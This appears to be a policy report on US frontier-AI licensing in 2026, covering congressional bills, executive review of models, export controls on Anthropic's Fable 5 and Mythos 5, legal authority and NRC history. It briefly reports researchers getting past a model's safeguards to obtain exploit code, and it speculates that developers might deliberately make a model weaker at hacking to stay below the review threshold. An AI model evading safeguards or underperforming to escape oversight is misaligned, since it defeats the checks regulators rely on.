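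Those numbers are nearly the same as in the July FRONTIER Act. The procedure angered critics. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the auditors. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Encode's Nathan Calvin objected because the court had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but was not instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Auditors could certify themselves, and LawAI's Charlie Bullock expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also overrode state safety laws without giving the department power to set its own standards.

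Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim describes it as a company that a capricious executive branch had already targeted, and a hostile commerce secretary could badly damage one developer with a 45-day suspension. But a court can review an emergency order soon after the secretary issues it, as the July FRONTIER Act provided. Making the department win its case first would protect Anthropic, but it would also delay the government when it had the least time to act, if a model really were about to cause a disaster. Still, the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes within days. Its head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough".

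### The three bills of December 2026

By the first week of December, Congress had three stronger proposals. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who had outlined their SAFE AI Act in November, released a discussion draft. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found the same basic structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

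Of these bills, only MONITOR would create a license. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would put into law something like the review that the executive branch already runs. Private verification organizations would evaluate the models. Because the requirement applies only to release, a company would not need approval for models it used solely for its own research.

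The revised FRONTIER Act dropped the July version's preemption of state safety laws but kept its reliance on private auditors. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Without a binding standard, it is hard to predict how the power to block models would be used. A cautious official might never use it, and developers would have little to measure their models against beforehand. The revision has no Republican sponsor so far. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the bill.

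The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

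Hashim and colleagues describe SAFE as giving the secretary a veto, while MONITOR requires the developer to wait for approval. The difference matters most when the agency is slow or undecided. MONITOR would then hold up the release, whereas a veto would let a model that met the standards go ahead unless the secretary acted, just as a drug trial can proceed if the FDA does not object. Hashim and colleagues still rank SAFE as the strongest of the three, and they are probably right, because evaluators who see a model before the company starts using it can catch problems that a licensing review at release would catch months later, if at all. SAFE's strictness in practice would depend on standards that nobody has written yet.

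The act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. At the current rate of growth, the largest training runs would be roughly eight times bigger by then. In the meantime the government would depend on the emergency powers, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that it is much easier to authorize a shutdown than to specify the evidence that should trigger one.

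None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. SAFE was the only bipartisan bill of the three, with Maloy as its one Republican backer. The table compares the three bills with S. 2938, the July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft.

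| Bill | Trigger | Gate | Standard | Decision-maker | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (September 2025) | Training above 10^26 operations | Release, open to any developer that cooperates with testing | None for test results | Energy Department tests; nobody approves | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger developers | None; emergency orders can halt development, internal use or deployment | For audits, benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for orders, imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed auditors assess; commerce secretary issues orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking an order |
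| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier models | None; a court can block release or use | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Court order blocking the model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (December 2026) | Advanced models | None; the government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standard | Commerce Department regulator, with private auditors | Blocking of the model |
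| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced models | Release, with approval required | Evaluations under the regulator's system | Commerce Department regulator, with private evaluators | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Frontier models | Testing before internal use and before release; the secretary can block release | Safety standards set by the government | Commerce secretary, with government evaluators inside companies | Civil penalties, emergency halts, liability to third parties |

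## Does the United States already license frontier models in practice?

The United States came close to licensing frontier models for about four weeks in the summer of 2026. No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, and the executive order President Trump signed on June 2 explicitly disclaims any such requirement. But ten days later the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI then held back a model at the administration's request. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning a review that is legally voluntary but that developers cannot skip in practice. It is harder to tell whether that description still fits, because the administration has not published the rules it finished in August.

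### From the FDA comparison to a voluntary order

The dispute began with Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Anthropic announced it in early April and gave access only to selected organizations, through its Project Glasswing program. The company wanted to add about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organizations, but the White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The government had no formal process for reviewing such a model, only CAISI's voluntary testing, which had produced more than 40 evaluations by early May, including some of unreleased models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

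On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order to create such a process. Developers would release models that might create vulnerabilities only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted him. Taken literally, this would be approval regulation, with the burden of proof on the developer.

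Other officials quickly backed away from the idea. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argued that the real issue was Chinese and other models, which would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months whatever American labs did. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reported that Hassett himself later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Sacks's point is a good reason to strengthen computer defenses quickly but a weaker argument against a short review, because if rivals are six months behind, defenders who get a model a few weeks before the public can use the time to fix their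 systems.

The White House scheduled the order's signing for May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. According to Lawfare, Sacks had called Trump that morning, and one official said the call "derailed" the order. Under the unsigned draft, the government would have asked developers to submit models for review 90 days ahead. The version Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

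Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

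The 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to the other trusted partners. The developer might then spend several more weeks with those partners before a public launch. The order puts no limit on that stage, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

The disclaimer is also narrower than it sounds. Section 3(c) only stops agencies from citing that section as authority for a licensing scheme. Section 5 does not change their existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department already administered export controls.

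### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

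Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When they used this method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

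Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much older ones, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic's account of its own product is accurate, the government withdrew a model for an ability that customers could still buy elsewhere, which would have done little for security. Anthropic had warned on June 12 that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

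The Commerce Department eased the controls in stages. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Axios reported that several agencies had by then decided Fable 5 was safe to return, but that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back in public use the next day.

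The Commerce Department dropped its requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. To get the requirement lifted, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, report serious safeguard failures quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. These promises look a lot like license conditions, although Anthropic's post names no penalty for breaking them.

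For those 18 days, Anthropic needed a license to export the models or transfer them within the country. Lutnick told the company in a letter of June 30 that a license was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In a public post, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

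### How OpenAI came to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its planned launch on June 26. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model to only about 20 companies, all with government approval. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

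When another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, a White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had boasted of approving Fable 5.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was responding to a request. It might have complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, but it had other reasons to cooperate. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI called the limited launch "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". A company that feared a ban could give the same explanation, since cooperating would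 also be its quickest path to a broad release.

### The unpublished framework and the White House accord

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

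The next step was public but much weaker. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a White House accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to set up internal controls over their models, allow outside evaluations, and have an independent board committee review progress. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

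The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the board committee's review by the same date. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore release a new model before its auditor had done any work and still keep its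 pledge.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The fullest case for the label is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps did so together, because the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every later model. The administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

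Conner is at least as worried about abuse. The Pentagon has been fighting in court to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company and the defense secretary disagreed over how the military may use its models. An administration that can delay releases in secret could punish a company it dislikes, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but he wants Congress to grant that power openly, with disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

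By contrast, CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the June order as evidence that people who favor fast AI development still dominated the administration. The order supports this reading because it does not compel companies to share any information about their latest models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted, and Trump signed it only after cutting the review period by two-thirds. But looking at the order alone misses the export controls, which gave the government its leverage.

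A license has a trigger, a standard, a power to refuse and usually a way to appeal. The 2026 system has some of these much more fully than others.

Alder, the imaginary developer, could not tell whether the review applied to its model. The order's trigger is a model's hacking ability, as measured by a classified benchmark, not its training compute. Alder could ask the government, an option the Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not offer, but in June the benchmark was not due for more than a month. The actual triggers were a report by another company's researchers and a request from the administration.

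There is also no public standard for a model to meet. Fable 5 became available again after its maker blocked one technique and made several promises, but Alder can learn very little from this about what its own model would have to achieve. Nuclear licensing also relies on broad judgment, but applicants can read the rule.

The power to refuse is the strongest part of Conner's case. The government kept a commercial model from its users for more than two weeks, which S. 2938 would not clearly allow, even though it makes tests compulsory. However, the directive covered only foreign nationals, and it became a total ban because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. A developer that could do so could have kept serving Americans. The threat may therefore weaken as companies build nationality checks, though losing every foreign customer would still be very expensive.

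Companies have almost no way to appeal. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce against the government, and Anthropic got its models back through negotiation, with help from Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If officials maintain that they never grant permission, a company waiting for it has no decision to challenge. Whether the Commerce Department had the legal authority to issue its directive is a separate question.

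The label therefore fits Anthropic's case well and OpenAI's fairly well, but not the accord, under which officials approve nothing. The best evidence about the period since August would come from a developer declining the review and releasing a covered model anyway. If the government did nothing, the framework would be voluntary. Without such a case, Conner's account of the June events is more convincing than the White House's, but it depends on a threat that officials have carried out only once. Both companies disliked the arrangement and pressed for a settled process, so a predictable license might suit them better than an informal one, even if it were stricter.

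### The delays, and whether they affected training

The table lists the restrictions that Anthropic and the press described. It leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved by its own decision in September.

| Model | Restriction | Days | Who caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos (April) | Objection to adding about 70 companies | Not reported | White House |
| Fable 5 | Withdrawal from all users | 18, with access back the next day | Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic then disabled the model for everyone |
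| Mythos 5 | Withdrawal from all users | 14 for a first set of US organizations; 18 until the controls ended | Commerce Department and Anthropic, as for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 | Launch to about 20 approved companies instead of the public | 13 | OpenAI, at the administration's request |

These delays are short. Thirteen days is about a seventh of a three-month training run, and the wait doesn't delay the next model if the developer keeps training in the meantime. The list may well be incomplete, since a secret framework could have delayed a model after July without the public knowing.

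Neither Anthropic's two posts nor Axios's coverage of the June events mentions a training run that a company postponed, shrank or redesigned because of the government. The only training Anthropic reports is for the new classifier, which works alongside the model. The lack of other reports is weak evidence that no other training changed, because companies rarely disclose their training plans and the reporters were mostly asking when customers would get access. But one would expect a review at release to leave training unchanged, since all of these models already existed. The request to OpenAI, as Axios reported it, also did not prevent the company's own researchers from using GPT-5.6 while the public waited.

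The directive to Anthropic could have affected research more directly, because it barred the company's foreign employees from using the new models. If many of its researchers were foreign nationals who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's research would have slowed during those 18 days. Anthropic has not said whether that happened. It has also promised the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. That computing power might otherwise have gone into training, but without a figure, outsiders cannot judge the effect.

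A developer might also respond by training its next model to be worse at hacking, so that it stays below the threshold for review. This is difficult because the benchmark is secret, and the developer does not know how much worse the model would have to be. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, so a company that asked about a model early enough could find out while it still had time to change the training.

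## What legal authority would a licensing agency need?

A licensing agency would need an act of Congress. No existing statute clearly lets the federal government forbid an American company to train a model or offer it to other Americans, and a president cannot create that power by executive order. The act would have to be unusually explicit, because courts now read broad claims of agency power narrowly. Developers could still challenge parts of it under the First Amendment. Since June 2026, Congress can probably no longer make the agency independent of the president.

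### Why an executive order is not enough

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the administration could not lawfully have set up a mandatory licensing scheme without citing an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The June 2026 order cites no such statute, so Trump gave up little by disclaiming mandatory licensing in it.

Two Supreme Court decisions have made it much riskier for an agency to use an old statute to regulate a new problem. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to defend a rule that pushed coal plants to generate less power or subsidize cleaner sources. The Court held that a change this large to the energy market needed "clear congressional authorization". Under this principle, called the major questions doctrine,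 an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear words from Congress. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court stopped requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still consider how thorough and consistent the agency's reading has been.

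Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, are certain that licensing would raise a major question. They find that no agency has authority over the capabilities of general-purpose models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. If the Commerce Department, without new legislation, required Alder, the imaginary developer, to get a license for its training run, Alder could argue in court that Congress had not authorized this, and it would very probably win.

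Congress could leave some rules to the agency, but it would have to make clear which activities the agency may license. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides those activities into setting up a computing cluster, training a model and deploying it. When Smith wrote in January 2024, courts might still have deferred to an agency's reading of a vague word. After *Loper Bright*, if Congress authorized licenses only for "deployment", the agency might lose a case over whether that word covers internal use, because a judge could read it differently.

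Smith also considered where to put the agency. The options were the Commerce Department, which had experience with export controls; the Energy Department, which had national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets; and a new commission. Part of the case for Commerce was that President Biden's 2023 executive order had made it the recipient of developers' safety reports. But presidents can revoke executive orders, and Trump later revoked this one.

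The statute would also have to let the agency write rules quickly. Under the ordinary procedure that Mark and Scher describe, the White House may review a proposed rule for up to 90 days, the public then has at least 30 days to comment, and the White House may review the final version for another 90 days. With both reviews at their limits, that would take seven months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer comments. For complex rules, the comment period can last 180 days, which would bring the total to about a year. At the current rate, the largest training runs would grow fourfold in that time, so a new compute threshold could be out of date before it took effect. Congress can waive the comment period and the White House review, but it would be unwise to waive the research behind a rule, because courts strike down rules that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict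 the agency's own evidence.

### How far existing powers go

Export control law has come closest to supporting a license. In June, the Commerce Department applied it to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

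According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds, a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on military-intelligence uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the regulation odd, because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals in general.

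Both grounds also depend on an export taking place. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things that Commerce might treat as an export. The model's weights are the strongest candidate, since they are the technology itself. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect a company's foreign employees. Certain outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, might also count, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Access to a running model is the hardest to classify as an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law does not cover it.

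On June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's legal theory plausible. The Harvard essay, which analyzes the letter's text, is more skeptical. The regulations require a "release" of technology, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could answer that access amounts to release because foreign companies can train their own models on a model's answers, a method called distillation. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with effort. The Harvard essay has the stronger argument. A company sued over the directive on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

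Even if Commerce were right about access, export law could not support a general license. Commerce could stop Alder from sending its weights abroad or sharing them with foreign staff, but not from training a model in Ohio with American staff, using it internally, or selling it to customers whose US citizenship Alder had checked. Export law also does little to limit open release because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains, the regulations generally do not cover software that its maker publishes without restrictions.

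The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry toward national defense, works better for gathering information. Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report on their training runs, security and test results. Some critics argued that a law about production could not authorize these reporting requirements, an objection the institute finds legally dubious. Nobody sued before Trump revoked the order, so no court ruled on the question.

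The act could in theory do more, because it lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense. The institute suggests that the government could use this power to reserve scarce chips for companies that met its licensing requirements, which would come close to a training gate. The institute calls this unprecedentedly aggressive, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended. Mark and Scher reply that the act exists to secure supplies for the government, not to keep products off the market, and that weights are not scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. A court applying the major questions doctrine would probably agree with them. Congress also has to keep renewing the act, and the 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

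A less noticed section of the act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The institute suggests that developers could use it to agree on how fast to increase the size of training runs. Such an agreement might slow the whole industry without licensing, but only if the companies were willing to make one.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it might support a ban on selling model access to a hostile country. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to control "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Like export law, the act also depends on a foreign connection, which a domestic training run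 may not have.

### The First Amendment objection

A developer could concede that Congress had clearly authorized a license and still argue that the Constitution forbids it. The argument has three premises:

1. Computer code is speech.
2. Requiring a license before someone may release code is a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that applies before the speech takes place.
3. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid.

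The main support for the first premise comes from lawsuits over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. He wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read, but arms-export rules required a license. He sued, and a federal district court agreed in 1996 that the program was speech. On appeal, as Mark and Scher read the case, the Ninth Circuit declined to extend this protection to object code, which instructs machines rather than people. They add that the decision is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it.

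These cases protect some code, but not every program for every purpose. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write, but not a model's weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody reads. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher's view also calls for some caution because Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development, and the institute's page for the project, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), describes the analysis as "a starting point for future work".

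The second premise is sound wherever the license covers protected speech, but the third is too simple. To ban a publication outright, the government must show that publishing it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It met that test in 1979, when a district court stopped a magazine from printing what were supposedly instructions for making a hydrogen bomb. Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes that have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and that place the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. The letter to Anthropic would do badly under these conditions, because it set no public standard and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

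The rule on the burden of proof could matter a great deal because it reverses the usual rule for licenses. If the agency had to justify refusing a license, inconclusive safety tests would help Alder rather than count against it.

The objection is strongest against requiring a license to publish weights, because Bernstein also wanted to publish. But weights look more like object code than like Snuffle's source code, and courts have since upheld restrictions on software because of what it does, such as defeating copy protection or helping people make untraceable guns. Requiring a license to publish dangerous weights would probably survive a court challenge, especially if researchers could still publish papers and training code freely.

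Customers who buy access to a model receive answers instead of code, so *Bernstein* and *Junger* are of little help to a company selling that access. It would have to argue that the answers are speech. Mark and Scher think they probably count as the user's own speech, amplified by the model. Listeners have First Amendment rights too. A license that depended on a model's political opinions would therefore be very hard to defend in court. A rule that tests whether a model will give instructions for a biological weapon also concerns content, so a court might require it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few rules meet that standard, but Mark and Scher expect this one could. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack on the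 United States was imminent. Mark and Scher are less sure that judges would accept a more speculative danger, such as losing control of a model.

The First Amendment objection is weakest against a license requirement for training, because running a training computation communicates nothing to anyone. A developer could reply that a government can suppress speech by restricting what speakers need to produce it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But a compute threshold applies whatever the model will later write, so a court would probably uphold it if it was substantially related to an important government interest, which is a much easier test for the government to meet. A training license does, however, need new legislation more than any other kind of license.

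### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 would have given licensing to an independent body. The obvious model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a five-member body that took over reactor licensing after Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The old commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and promotion eventually went to the Energy Department. The president could remove a commissioner of the new body only for a cause such as neglect of duty, so a commissioner could vote against a reactor the White House wanted without being fired for it.

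Trump broke with this arrangement in June 2025 by firing Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025) quotes Hanson as saying the president fired him without cause and "contrary to existing law". A White House spokesperson replied that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

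The White House has other ways to control the NRC. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them, and that the president settles any disagreement between the two. Three officials told Camacho that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, thus gained the kind of influence over the NRC that Congress had tried to prevent in 1974.

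A year after Hanson's firing, the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for his complaint. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Court held that Congress could not limit the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. The majority reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who wields that power. The Court left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling because of its distinct history.

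The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) concludes that the NRC is now an ordinary executive agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious, since the Court ruled only on the Federal Trade Commission, but it also concludes that members of similar bodies likely serve at the president's pleasure. The same would probably be true of an AI licensing agency's members, because the agency would write binding rules, deny licenses to private companies, and have no history to support an exception.

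Congress could still make it harder for a president to push a decision through. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that would need the vote of at least one commissioner from the minority party. These rules would also slow the agency down, and if a license needed a supermajority, a deadlock would mean no license. The Court also distinguished executive power from investigating and informing, so Congress might be able to protect an AI testing board that reported its findings and left the licensing decision to someone else.

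The statute itself would offer more protection. The Regulatory Review points out that *Loper Bright* also constrains presidents, who can no longer choose among several reasonable readings of a law and expect judges to defer. If Congress wrote precise standards, an official who approved an unsafe model under pressure, or refused a safe one to punish its maker, would have to defend that decision in court. Judges would help less where the standard called for technical judgment, and they would usually step in only after the agency had acted.

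*Slaughter* makes little difference to the three bills of December 2026, because all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can already fire. Under any of them, the speed and strictness of licensing could change with each president. Congress would also find it hard to take back the licensing power. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto any attempt to shrink an agency's authority, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him.

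## What did NRC licensing do to the pace of nuclear power?

Licensing by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made American reactors slower and more expensive to build. Most of the delay seems to have come from requirements that changed during construction, and much less from waiting for a permit. But licensing probably wasn't the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors. Orders collapsed in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand fell far short of forecasts. Since 2025 the NRC has cut its reviews of new plants to about a year and a half, but none of those plants is running yet.

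### Where the NRC can stop or change a plant

The original procedure, in Part 50 of the NRC's rules, requires two permissions. To get a construction permit, a company submits a safety analysis of its design and site. The NRC's staff decide whether the application is complete enough to review, then examine the design, the geology, the surrounding population and the emergency plans, and write an environmental impact statement, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, does its own review. The law requires a public hearing even if nobody objects, and opponents can petition to take part as full parties.

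A company with a construction permit still needs an operating license to run the plant. Getting one involves a final safety analysis, another review and, if someone with an affected interest asks for it, another hearing. Investors feared this second decision most, because it came after the company had spent nearly all the money. The worst case was the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which NRRI (1980) expected to cost at least five times the first estimate. The county and state then refused to take part in evacuation planning, which held up the operating license for years. By the time the NRC granted a full-power license in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant.

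The NRC can also halt construction. In 1982, when the Zimmer plant in Ohio was about 97% complete, the NRC stopped safety-related work there because the plant's quality records were poor. The owners eventually converted the plant to coal.

Changes to the rules did more widespread damage. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the NRC ordered a string of design changes in the 1970s and 1980s to plants already under construction. A new rule on separating electrical cables, for example, could force a builder to reroute cables it had already installed. Since the 1980s the NRC has generally had to show that a change it imposes on an approved plant is worth the cost, unless the change is needed to make the plant adequately safe.

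In 1989 the NRC added a second procedure, Part 52, to reduce the risk of a late refusal. A company can now get a combined license, which covers both construction and operation and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The NRC checks the results before the company loads fuel. Opponents can get a hearing at that stage only by showing that the plant has failed or will fail those tests.

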